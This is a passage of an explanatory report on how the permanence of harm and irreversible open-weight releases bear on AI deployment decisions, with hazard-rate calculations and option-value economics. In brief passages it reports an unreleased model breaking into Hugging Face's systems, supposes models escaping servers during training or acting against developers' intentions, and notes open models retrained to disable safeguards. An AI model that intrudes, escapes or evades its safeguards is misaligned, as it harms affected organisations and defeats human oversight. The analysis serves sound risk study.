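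Permanence removes the chance to use what people learn later, which is a separate reason for caution. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) therefore proposes separate principles for irreversible and catastrophic harms. It recommends paying to keep open the option of preventing irreversible harms later when regulators know too little about them, and taking special precautions against the worst cases of catastrophic harm. Both principles can apply to a harm such as a pandemic.

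### Permanence in company and EU documents

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles its models' most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible to realise in the same way without advanced AI) and "instantaneous or irremediable". A risk meets the last criterion if people feel the damage at once, or if the damage is "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

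Irremediable harm is therefore only one of two alternative criteria that OpenAI uses. A cyberattack that caused $300 billion of damage in an afternoon could qualify even if insurers and governments later covered all the losses. Under both alternatives, little useful can be done once the event has happened, either because the harm is already complete or because nothing can stop it.

"Irremediable" in this sense also differs slightly from "permanent". If someone releases a pathogen, most of the deaths come later. Vaccines and isolation may prevent many of them, which would make the harm partly remediable, but every death that occurs is permanent.

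The framework has a separate criterion for the size of a harm. A "severe" harm is one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracked three areas under these rules: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. OpenAI called the risk from self-improvement "potentially irremediable" because progress might accelerate in ways that are hard to follow. This is closer to lost flexibility than to irreplaceable loss, because the acceleration could leave people unable to correct what happens next even if it didn't hurt anyone itself.

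The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists several characteristics that can contribute to a *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. These include whether the harm is difficult or impossible to reverse and how quickly it develops. Because irreversibility is only one of these contributing characteristics, a risk can be systemic without being irreversible.

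OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the EU code and a Californian law, uses the size of a harm as its test. Its definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. The deaths would be permanent, while much of the property damage could probably be compensated, but either meets the definition. These thresholds are a sensible way to decide which incidents deserve attention, but they don't help a developer tell which incidents it could still put right afterwards.

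OpenAI's criteria may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was still using the framework's risk levels on 3 September, when its *Safety overview* (2026) rated its new model GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity capability "Critical", the highest level.

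### What permanence changes in a decision

A simple calculation shows why the grade of a harm matters before anyone knows whether the harm will happen. Let *p* be the chance of the harm, *L* the size of the loss and *r* the share of the loss that people can repair. Leaving aside the cost of the repair itself, the expected loss that remains is

*p* × *L* × (1 − *r*).

Suppose an AI-assisted attack has a 2% chance of destroying a research archive worth $100 million to the company that owns it. A filter on the AI model would halve that chance. If the company could recover 90% of the archive's value from backups, the filter would reduce the expected loss after recovery from $200,000 to $100,000. If the company had no backups and the loss were permanent, the filter would reduce the expected loss from $2 million to $1 million, so it would be worth ten times as much.

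A decision-maker can protect against a permanent harm only before it occurs, by making it less likely or limiting how large it becomes. An investigation after a death may prevent another one, but it cannot help the person who died.

Whether a harm can be repaired can depend on preparations made beforehand. Waghmare and Sufi allow an agent's action to move into the restorable class if the system has saved the earlier state and confirmed this before the agent acts. Without that confirmation, the action returns to its original class. They applied the rule to recordings of earlier runs in which agents had added text to files 59 times. Fifteen of these cases met the conditions for a simulated backup, which restored all 15 files exactly. A backup cannot undo a disclosure, because people who have seen a document's contents will still know them.

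Monitoring helps only if someone can step in before the harm is complete. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's models during training and testing, and aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. In the most urgent cases, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An hour may be quick enough to interrupt an attack that takes a day, but a model can post a confidential file online in seconds, so for that kind of harm OpenAI has to rely on measures such as cutting the model off from the internet.

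Permanence also limits how far a developer can responsibly rely on trial and error. A developer can release a billing assistant and correct its mistakes as complaints arrive, but it would be irresponsible to release a model to find out whether it helps people make a pathogen. OpenAI acknowledges in the Preparedness Framework that new kinds of severe risk may require significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. For capabilities at the Critical level, the framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

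## How does an irreversible release raise the chance of a permanent harm?

Withdrawing a model can stop people from causing a permanent harm with its help, but it cannot repair one that has already occurred. The benefit of withdrawal depends on two quantities. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that the harm occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. The *exposure time* is how long people who might cause the harm can use the model.

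Suppose the hazard rate stays constant at *h* a year and the exposure time is *T* years. To find the chance of a catastrophe, divide the *T* years into *n* short intervals. The chance of a catastrophe in any one interval is about *hT*/*n*, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *hT*/*n*) multiplied by itself *n* times. As the intervals become shorter, this product approaches exp(−*hT*), where exp(*x*) means the constant *e*, about 2.718, to the power *x*. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

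1 − exp(−*hT*).

The product *hT* is the cumulative hazard. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper about slowing AI development, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year. The cumulative hazard is then 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is about 11%. The probability is slightly lower than the cumulative hazard because a later month adds risk only if no catastrophe happened in the earlier ones. If the hazard changes over time, the same formula works with the hazard added up over the whole period in place of *hT*.

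### Six months against ten years

Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a model creates a hazard of 1% a year that someone will use it to start a deadly pandemic. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after six months, the chance of such a pandemic is 0.5%. If the developer publishes the weights and people can use them for ten years, the chance is 9.5%, about 19 times as high.

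The pandemic would be equally permanent in both cases, but the hosted model is less dangerous because for nine and a half years nobody can use it to start one.

The difference shrinks if the world gets better at defending itself. If defences halve the hazard every two years, the open model's risk falls from 9.5% to 2.8%. Most of that risk comes early, so it would still round to 2.8% if people used the weights forever. With a constant hazard of 1% a year, the risk would reach 63% after a century and keep rising towards certainty. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) proves more generally that civilisation can survive technological risks in the long run only if the cumulative hazard stays finite, which roughly means that the world must keep getting safer.

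The example assumes that the hazard drops to zero on the day of withdrawal, which is too optimistic because users keep the knowledge and outputs they have already obtained. If 5% of the hazard remained for the other nine and a half years, the hosted model's risk would rise from 0.5% to 1.0%, still far below 9.5%.

Some experts have put the biological danger from all AI models together close to 1% a year. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but a follow-up test found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so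 by April 2025.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research centre GovAI, reaches similar numbers with a different method, combining historical cases with expert judgement. If AI enabled many more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. No single model would cause the whole increase, so 1% a year is probably much too high for a typical release.

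### Weaker monitoring and longer exposure

Giving both deployments the same hazard understates the open model's risk, because an open-weight model is also harder to supervise while people are using it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already shared thousands of open-weight text models retrained specifically to disable the safeguards.

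Suppose the hazard is 1% a year with monitoring and 3% without it. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe for each combination of hazard and exposure time.

| | **Six months of exposure** | **Ten years of exposure** |
|---|---|---|
| **1% a year (monitored)** | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| **3% a year (unmonitored)** | 1.5% | 25.9% |

Weaker monitoring alone raises the chance of a permanent harm from 0.5% to 1.5%, while longer exposure alone raises it to 9.5%. An open release weakens monitoring and lengthens exposure, which raises the chance to 25.9%. Weaker monitoring triples the cumulative hazard and longer exposure multiplies it by 20, so together they multiply it by 60.

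If the developer never withdraws a hosted model, the model belongs in the top right-hand cell. It still benefits from monitoring, but the power to withdraw it has made no difference. The 0.5% figure applies only if the developer ends access after six months. The calculation does not cover what would prompt the developer to do so, or whether a warning would come before the catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives some idea of how much control over a model might matter. The experts put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if two kinds of measures were also in place. One would require the most advanced models to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks. The other would require companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA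 to screen their customers and orders.

The measures removed roughly nine tenths of the added risk above the 0.3% baseline. It is unclear how much of this reduction is due to the closed weights, because screening would also work against people who use open-weight models.

Developers can lower the hazard of an open-weight model before publishing it, but the easiest methods do not last. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that retraining an open model on fewer than 100 examples can undo techniques meant to make it resist misuse. Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to work better, since the model then has no hidden knowledge to recover. Casper and colleagues report good results for biology, although filtering did not work for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They also doubt that filtering can remove skills closely tied to useful ones, such as the hacking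 skills that people need to defend a network.

Such a method is worth more for an open-weight model than for one the developer will soon withdraw. In the table, lowering the hazard from 3% to 1% reduces the risk by one percentage point over six months and by about 16 points over ten years.

### When withdrawal makes little difference

If all the risk comes at the moment of release, how long the model stays available does not affect the chance of harm. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe as soon as it goes online and is harmless afterwards if it does not. The chance of catastrophe is 5% whether the developer withdraws the model a day later, a year later or never.

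Withdrawal also makes little difference if the hazard is extremely high. A hazard rate can be greater than 1 because it is not a probability. At a hazard of 5 a year, the average wait for the catastrophe is 2.4 months. There is a 92% chance that it happens within six months, so withdrawing the model then is probably too late. Gan's scenario for the arrival of AI that outperforms top human experts reaches an even higher hazard of 1.20 a month, or 14.4 a year. If that hazard stayed constant, the chance of catastrophe within one month would be about 70%. This scenario too is an illustration, because it rests on another group's assumption that the whole period carries a 75% risk.

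Between these extremes, the value of withdrawal follows from a short calculation. Let *W* be the time until the developer withdraws the hosted model, and *T* the time for which people could use an open-weight version. Withdrawal prevents a catastrophe only if the catastrophe has not happened by time *W*, which has a probability of exp(−*hW*), and would otherwise have happened between *W* and *T*, which has a probability of 1 − exp(−*h*(*T* − *W*)). Multiplying the two gives

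exp(−*hW*) − exp(−*hT*).

If the hazard is the same under open release and hosting, this is also the difference between their chances of catastrophe. The table gives it for *W* = six months and *T* = ten years.

| **Hazard per year** | **Hosted, withdrawn after six months** | **Open for ten years** | **Difference in percentage points** |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 4.9% | 63.2% | 58 |
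| 0.32 | 14.8% | 95.9% | 81 |
| 1 | 39.3% | almost 100% | 61 |
| 5 | 91.8% | almost 100% | 8 |

The difference is largest at *h* = ln(*T*/*W*)/(*T* − *W*), where ln is the natural logarithm. Here *h* is about 0.32 a year, and the difference is 81 percentage points. At this hazard, harm is unlikely within six months but almost certain within ten years.

The differences in the top and bottom rows are almost the same size. At 0.01 a year, the hosted model is fairly safe and the open one is 19 times as dangerous. At 5 a year, though, both are so dangerous that no responsible developer would deploy either.

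The faster a developer withdraws a model, the higher the hazard must be for withdrawal to come too late. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 three days after releasing it. Even at a hazard of 5 a year, the chance of a catastrophe within three days is 4%.

The same arithmetic limits what anyone can learn from a quiet period after a release. Even at a hazard of 5 a year, there is a 56% chance of six quiet weeks like those after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. At 1% a year, the chance of a quiet year is 99%, so a quiet year is almost no help in telling a hazard of 1% from zero. Özcan and colleagues are therefore right to be cautious about such periods. Several quiet years, however, are strong evidence against hazards as high as 5 a year for the models that people have been using all that time.

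### State risks and step risks

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes two kinds of risk, which helps to show which AI dangers depend on exposure time. A *state risk* comes from being in a certain situation and grows with the time spent in it. A *step risk* comes from moving into a new situation, and generally does not depend on how long the move takes. The EA Forum wiki entry *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, because a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029.

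*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses a medical comparison to connect irreversible release with permanent harm. A patient with severe heart disease faces a small daily risk of dying, which adds up for as long as the disease goes untreated. Surgery carries a much higher risk, but the patient faces it only once.

The wiki entry describes AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, but writers who classify AI this way usually mean the creation of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that total existential risk would probably stop rising soon afterwards, because either the catastrophe would have happened or the superintelligence could prevent all others. A model such as GLM-5.3 cannot protect humanity from every other danger, so this reasoning does not show that exposure time is irrelevant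 to its release.

Gan counts both kinds of risk for AI. Using a model creates a state risk, because the longer it is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developer's intentions. Training a stronger model creates a step risk, because nobody yet knows its properties. Gan's scenario assumes that the hazard is divided equally between the two, but nobody has measured the true shares.

Misuse of a released model is mostly a state risk, because each additional year gives more people time to find the model, learn to use it and attempt an attack. But the hazard need not be constant. The danger of cyberattacks, for example, could be highest in the first weeks, because attackers may use a new model to find software flaws before the owners have repaired them.

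Training an unusually capable model is a step risk that comes before the decision about how to release it. If the model escapes from the developer's servers during training, it makes no difference whether the developer planned to host it or publish its weights. The same is true if the danger lies entirely in connecting the model to the internet for the first time.

However, an open release can turn a single step into many. Once people have the weights, they can retrain the model, give it new tools or combine it with other systems, and each major change produces an untested system. Suppose each change has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a developer makes one change and then stops, the added risk is 0.1%, but if other people make 100 independent changes, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5%. The risk from each change does not depend on time, but the number of changes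 does, so the total risk behaves much like a state risk.

People can leave a dangerous state by going back to the previous one or by moving on to a safer one. Developers can go back by withdrawing a hosted model, if no equivalent model is available elsewhere. After an open release, people can only move on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that society cannot go back. In their model, faster technological progress can lower the total risk by shortening the time spent in dangerous states, but only if later technology makes the world safer.

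### Harms that recur and harms that happen once

The total damage from repairable harms grows with each event. Suppose criminals use a model to commit 200 frauds a year, and each costs a bank $5,000 in refunds. The refunds total $500,000 after six months and $10 million after ten years. If the developer withdraws the model after five years, it still prevents the 1,000 frauds that would have occurred in the next five.

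Human extinction can happen only once, so the value of withdrawing a model late depends on whether extinction has already happened. At a hazard of 0.32 a year, there is an 80% chance that it has happened within five years, in which case withdrawal prevents nothing. In the remaining 20% of cases, withdrawal is worth as much as it was at the start, because none of the loss has occurred yet.

When the hazard is low, the expected number of repeatable events is almost the same as the chance of at least one event. At a hazard of 1% a year over ten years, the expected number is 0.1 and the chance of at least one is 9.5%. At a hazard of 5 a year the two results differ greatly, because ten years would bring an average of 50 frauds or other repeatable events but at most one extinction.

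Many permanent harms can happen more than once. A pandemic that kills a million people does not prevent a second one, and every leaked medical record is a separate loss. For these harms, 1 − exp(−*hT*) gives the chance of at least one event but understates the expected damage. Withdrawing a model after the first event also makes sense, because it makes a second one less likely.

### How the danger of old weights changes

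The danger from a published file can change even though the file does not, because people find new ways to use it and to defend against it. The table shows what this could mean for a model whose hazard starts at 1% a year.

| **How the hazard changes** | **First six months** | **Ten years** |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every two years | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Doubles over two years, then halves every two years | 0.5% | 8.0% |
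| Stays constant | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Doubles every two years | 0.5% | 59% |

The six-month figures are the same after rounding, while the ten-year figures range from 2.8% to 59%. A developer that can withdraw a hosted model only needs to predict the near future and can revise the prediction later, but one that publishes the weights relies on a forecast that covers the whole time people might use them.

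A published model can become more hazardous as people find better ways to use it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that people apply to a finished model, such as connecting it to a web browser, writing better instructions for it or choosing the best of several answers. It estimates that achieving the same gain through the original training would have taken more than five times as much computing power for most of the techniques, and more than 20 times as much for some. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people can afford to improve a published model.

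The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded from this review that policy may need to anticipate such improvements. Developers now build many of the techniques into their models before release, so the remaining gains may be smaller. The review measured benchmark scores, which only roughly indicate how useful a model is to an attacker.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged the same problem in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, writing that they might have underestimated gpt-oss's maximum ability when they tested it. In earlier studies, for instance, AI agents had become better at hacking when software helped them keep track of their work and delegate tasks to other agents. Willison (2026) quotes the security expert Thomas Ptacek, who believes that an open-weight model from 2025 could break into most networks if someone built the right software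 around it. This is one expert's opinion, not a test result, but if he is right, the danger of these models depends heavily on software that did not exist when developers released them.

Tse and colleagues therefore warn that comparing a model with existing tools at release does not establish how much harm it could cause later. They recommend new tests whenever the training, the available tools or the form of release changes materially. Once weights are published, defenders can use these tests only to learn what to prepare for.

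As computing gets cheaper, more people can run large models. Solaiman and colleagues note that a simple user interface can open a model to malicious users with few technical skills. A model that only companies and governments can run today may therefore have many more potential misusers in five years.

This effect is easy to overestimate, however. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of about 50 a year. Much of that fall can come from newer models that do the same work with less computing, so an old model does not become 50 times cheaper to run each year.

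The hazard from old weights also falls as newer models make them obsolete, because an attacker who can get a better model for less money has little reason to use the old one. But the world is no safer if the attacker switches models, and then the available substitutes matter more than the age of any one set of weights.

Better defences reduce the danger from a released model without anyone having to find or change its copies. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot rely on prevention alone once weights are public. Software companies can use stronger models to find and repair the flaws that an older model could exploit, and DNA suppliers can refuse suspicious orders whichever model the customer used.

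Research on making AI models themselves safer helps less. Gan's model assumes that safety research lowers the hazard of every later model, which is a reasonable assumption for a developer that controls its systems. A safer training method discovered in 2028 could improve that year's models, but it would not change a model file that someone downloaded in 2026. A hosted model from 2026 could at least get new filters, as Fable 5 did before its return in July.

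The balance probably differs between fields. In cybersecurity, owners can update their software within days, so the danger from a model of fixed ability could fall quickly after an initial period. Systems that nobody updates would remain vulnerable for longer. In biology, nobody can update the human body this way, and vaccines, disease monitoring and DNA screening take years to introduce across many countries. A model that gives useful help with making a pathogen could therefore stay dangerous long after programmers have stopped using it.

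## When is it worth waiting before a release that cannot be undone?

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can wait until it knows more about the model. Waiting delays the model's benefits, so it makes sense only if something useful may happen in the meantime, such as a test that reveals a danger.

Economists have studied whether to wait before doing something that cannot be undone since the 1970s, originally to work out when to build on unspoilt land. Their reasoning applies fairly well to AI models, but it needs to be extended to cover permanent harms that happen before anyone has learned that a model is dangerous.

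### Option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* brought the idea into environmental economics in 1974.

Suppose a government is considering flooding a valley to build a dam. If it waits a year, it can still build the dam, but once it floods the valley, it cannot get the valley back. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, officials would build the dam if its expected benefits exceeded its expected costs. They would treat the decision as now or never, ignoring the possibility of learning next year that the valley is more valuable than they thought.

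Arrow and Fisher assumed that this information arrives with time, whether or not the government builds. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. The government would learn just as much by waiting as by building early, so the prospect of learning can only strengthen the case for waiting, though it does not always justify waiting. Arrow and Fisher wrote that the effect of irreversibility is "to reduce the benefits" of an action, which one then weighs against the costs as usual.

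Even this modest conclusion has exceptions. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but it fails if people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

### A two-period example

Suppose a model yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a probability of 0.1 that it is dangerous, and everyone finds out at the end of period one whether it is. If people use a dangerous model in period two, it causes a loss of 150. The developer has three options:

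- It can publish the weights now. People will use the model in both periods, whatever they learn about it, so the expected value is 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 = 5.
- It can host the model now and withdraw it after period one if it is dangerous. The expected value is 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19.
- It can wait for one period and then publish the weights if the model is safe. The expected value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

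Publishing now has a positive expected value, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting has almost twice the expected value. By waiting, the developer gives up a benefit of 10 in period one but avoids a 10% chance of a net loss of 140 in period two, which is an expected loss of 14.

Hosting is the best choice in this example because it provides the first period's benefit and still lets the developer stop hosting the model. But some users, such as a hospital that must keep its data on its own machines, may need a copy of the weights. If the developer can serve its users only by publishing the weights, it should wait.

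Whether to wait depends on the probability of the danger, *p*. Publishing now is worth 20 − 150*p* and waiting is worth 10 − 10*p*, so waiting is better if *p* is above 7.1%. Publishing now still has a positive expected value as long as *p* is below 13.3%, so a developer that used the ordinary test of positive expected value would publish too early if *p* were between these two figures. At 5%, publishing now is worth 12.5 and waiting only 9.5, so a developer that could not host the model should publish it at once, even though the release cannot be undone.

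*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains that economists measure option value in two ways that are easy to confuse. One, the *quasi-option value*, goes back to Arrow, Fisher and Henry and is the value of learning to someone who waits. In the example, a developer that waited without learning anything would not publish in period two either, because the expected value of publishing would be 10 − 15 = −5. Waiting is therefore worth 0 without learning and 9 with it, so the quasi-option value is 9.

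The other measure, from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work on business investment, is how much being able to wait adds to the value of the best now-or-never choice. Here that is 9 − 5 = 4. Used correctly, both measures favour waiting. Publishing now is justified only if its expected value, 5, exceeds the quasi-option value, 9, whereas any Dixit-Pindyck value above zero is a reason to wait. Someone who confused the two measures and compared 5 with 4 would publish too early.

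Option value can also favour postponing a safety measure if its cost cannot be recovered, as Pindyck (2001) shows for pollution controls in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*.

### When the harm comes before the warning

In the example so far, a dangerous model does no damage until people know about the danger. Now suppose it also causes a permanent loss of 120 if people use it in period one, whether the developer hosts it or publishes the weights. With a 10% chance of danger, the expected loss is 12.

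| | **No loss in period one** | **Permanent loss of 120 in period one** |
|---|---|---|
| **Publish now** | 5 | −7 |
| **Host now** | 19 | 7 |
| **Wait, then publish if safe** | 9 | 9 |

Hosting is still better than publishing by 14, because the developer can withdraw the model after period one and prevent the loss in period two. But withdrawing it then is too late to prevent the permanent loss, and waiting is now better than hosting.

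Waiting is the better choice whenever the expected permanent loss in period one is greater than that period's benefit, which in the example means any permanent loss above 100. A developer that compared only hosting and publishing would easily miss this and host the model, because hosting has a positive value, far higher than that of publishing.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

A model with only two periods cannot show how much more willing people should become to use a technology as years pass without trouble. Acemoglu and Lensman study this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024, first a working paper in 2023) with a model of a whole economy. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur, meaning that the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses and from then on causes damage in every sector that still uses it.

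Three quantities describe the risk:

- μ is the current belief, expressed as a probability, that the disaster will ever come.
- λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming. The average wait is 1/λ years.
- η is the chance that a sector using the new technology when the disaster strikes cannot switch back.

Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of irreversible use of language models in secondary schools, where the models might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning. For a single AI model, η can stand for the chance that people keep using it after the developer wants to withdraw it. This chance would be close to 1 if the weights were published, and low but not zero if the model were hosted, because someone may have stolen a copy.

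Let *N* and *O* be the quality of the new and the old technology, α how well the new one suits a sector, and δ the damage it does there after a disaster, relative to its quality. The two technologies improve at the yearly rates *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ, and people discount the future at the rate ρ. The sector should adopt the new technology if

α*N* − *O* > μλη × [*O*/(ρ − *g*ₒ) − (α − δ)*N*/(ρ − *g*ₙ)].

The left side is the extra output per year. The expression in square brackets is the loss from being unable to switch back, and the letter *D* can stand for it. It consists of all the output that the old technology would have produced, plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output. (Acemoglu and Lensman concentrate on cases where δ is at least as large as α, so a sector that can switch back will always want to.) The condition then becomes

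yearly gain > μλη*D*.

Based on what people know today, μλ is the chance per year that the disaster strikes, and μλη is the chance per year that it strikes and the sector cannot escape.

If η were 0, the right side would be 0, and even a tiny gain would justify adopting the technology at once, however severe the disaster might be. This is because the damage in this model comes only from using the technology after the disaster has struck, so if every sector can switch back immediately, none suffers any damage. They do lose the use of a better technology, but they would have lost that even without adopting it early. The result therefore depends on the assumption that people can prevent all the damage by stopping in time.

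### How waiting changes the belief

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the longer a disaster fails to appear, the less likely people should think it is ever to come. After *t* years without one, the odds of a disaster, μ/(1 − μ), are multiplied by exp(−λ*t*).

In their numerical example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 0.05 a year, so a disaster, if one is coming, arrives after 20 years on average. By the formula, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. The chance η of being unable to switch back is 0.5, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old and new technologies start at the same level, and the old one improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%.

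With these numbers, it takes about 40 years before every sector should use the new technology. Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. The formula gives about 3% of sectors after 20 years and 78% after 40.

If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. Faster improvement makes the technology more useful, but the damage it could do also grows faster. More of its benefits also lie in the distant future, and a short delay now makes little difference to those.

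The 40 and 60 years are illustrations for a whole economy and are unsuitable as a timetable for releasing an AI model that may be obsolete within two years. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the true values are hugely uncertain.

### Adding a permanent loss to the model

Acemoglu and Lensman do not include a loss that occurs even if everyone stops using the technology at once. It is simple to extend their condition to cover one. Suppose a disaster causes a one-off permanent loss *K* wherever people are using the technology when it strikes. They suffer this loss whether or not they can switch back, so *K* is not multiplied by η. The condition becomes

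yearly gain > μλ(*K* + η*D*).

Suppose we believe there is a 10% chance that a disaster is coming, and that if it is, the average wait is 20 years. Then μλ = 0.005. If *D* = 100, the table shows how large the yearly gain has to be.

| | **Mostly reversible (η = 0.1)** | **Irreversible (η = 1)** |
|---|---|---|
| **No permanent loss (*K* = 0)** | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| **Large permanent loss (*K* = 1,000)** | 5.05 | 5.5 |

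If there is no permanent loss, an irreversible deployment needs ten times the yearly gain of a mostly reversible one to be worthwhile. A model with a yearly gain of 0.3 would then be worth hosting but not publishing. With a permanent loss of 1,000, it would not be worth deploying in either form.

The gap between the two columns is 0.45 in both rows, so reversibility is worth as much as before. But it probably changes the decision in fewer cases, because it matters only for models whose gain lies between the two thresholds. If models' gains were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 100, a quarter of them would lie between 0.05 and 0.5, but only about 1% between 5.05 and 5.5. If they were spread evenly on a linear scale, the two shares would be equal. Small gains are probably more common than large ones, so the first assumption is more realistic.

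*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) also includes a one-off loss. Commey compares hosted access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, and two kinds of immediate open release. He subtracts from each policy's value a cost for losses that arise because the model persists or cannot be recalled. In his baseline, this cost is zero for hosted access and positive for open weights, so it widens the gap between hosting and publishing, whereas *K* leaves the gap unchanged. The effect of a permanent loss on such a comparison therefore depends on whether the loss would also have happened with a hosted model.

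The company making the decision may also release a model for too small a gain. Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms adopt a risky technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. In the example with *K* = 1,000, a developer that expected to bear a fifth of all losses would publish the weights for a yearly gain of just over 1.1, although the gain would have to be 5.5 to justify release for society as a whole.

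### What the model leaves out

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They defend this as a simplification, on the grounds that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. The assumption suits a flaw that researchers can find in a laboratory, but not an attack carried out with an AI model's help, because the attacker needs access to the AI model.

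If disasters come from use, releasing a model makes one more likely, which is a further reason to wait. But a year without a disaster before the release would then be no evidence of safety, so waiting would not change the belief μ. Acemoglu and Lensman mention, as subjects for later research, that early adoption may increase the risk and that it may help people learn.

They also assume that everyone recognises the disaster immediately. Suppose instead that recognition takes six months, during which users of the technology lose 10. In the example with *K* = 0, the threshold for the mostly reversible deployment would rise from 0.05 to 0.095, because people who could have switched back would also suffer the early loss. The threshold for the irreversible deployment would remain at 0.5, since *D* already includes all the damage from the first day. Slow recognition therefore reduces the advantage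 of a hosted model over an open one.

### Learning from tests and learning from use

Waiting for information helps only if the developer can learn something before the release. In the two-period example, suppose that tests during the wait detect a dangerous model with probability *q*, and that the developer publishes the model if the tests miss the danger. Waiting is then worth 9 − 14(1 − *q*), as long as this is positive. This is 9 if the tests are perfect, but only 2 if they detect half of all dangerous models, which is less than the 5 from publishing immediately. Waiting is worthwhile only if the tests catch at least about 71% of dangerous models.

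Fisher and Hanemann contrast this with dependent learning, where people get the information only by going ahead. For instance, an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil there is off the coast of California. But biologists can study whether a threatened plant has medical uses without anyone developing the land. Fisher and Hanemann thought that most environmental decisions were like the plant example.

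Developers can learn about some risks of an AI model before release more easily than others. OpenAI could measure the hacking skills of gpt-oss without publishing it, but it is much harder to predict from tests what millions of people will do with a model. Joshua Gans (2024) gives the example of education in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. AI may demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, but in the longer run it may give them new and more personal ways to learn. A laboratory study could easily miss such slow changes.

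Gans therefore replaces Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption with the opposite one. In his model, the chance of discovering that a technology is harmful equals the share of people who use it. If people can stop later, this is a reason to start sooner. Suppose that use brings a benefit of 1 per period, that a harmful technology does damage of 5, and that the next period counts for 90% as much as this one. Without any learning, using the technology makes sense if the chance of harm is below 20%. With learning from use, Gans's reasoning justifies using it up to a 32% chance of harm, because people can stop if they discover the harm.

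The result is mixed if people cannot stop using the technology. A planner who would otherwise have adopted it fully should hold back, while one who would have rejected it may want to start on a small scale to learn more. In another paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) compares two competing technologies and again assumes that people learn about harm only by using them, so a technology that nobody adopts stays as uncertain as before.

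This assumption changes the best choice in the two-period example with the permanent loss of 120. If the danger appears only when the model is used, a developer that waits learns nothing and should not publish the model afterwards, so waiting is worth 0 instead of 9. Hosting, worth 7, then becomes the best option.

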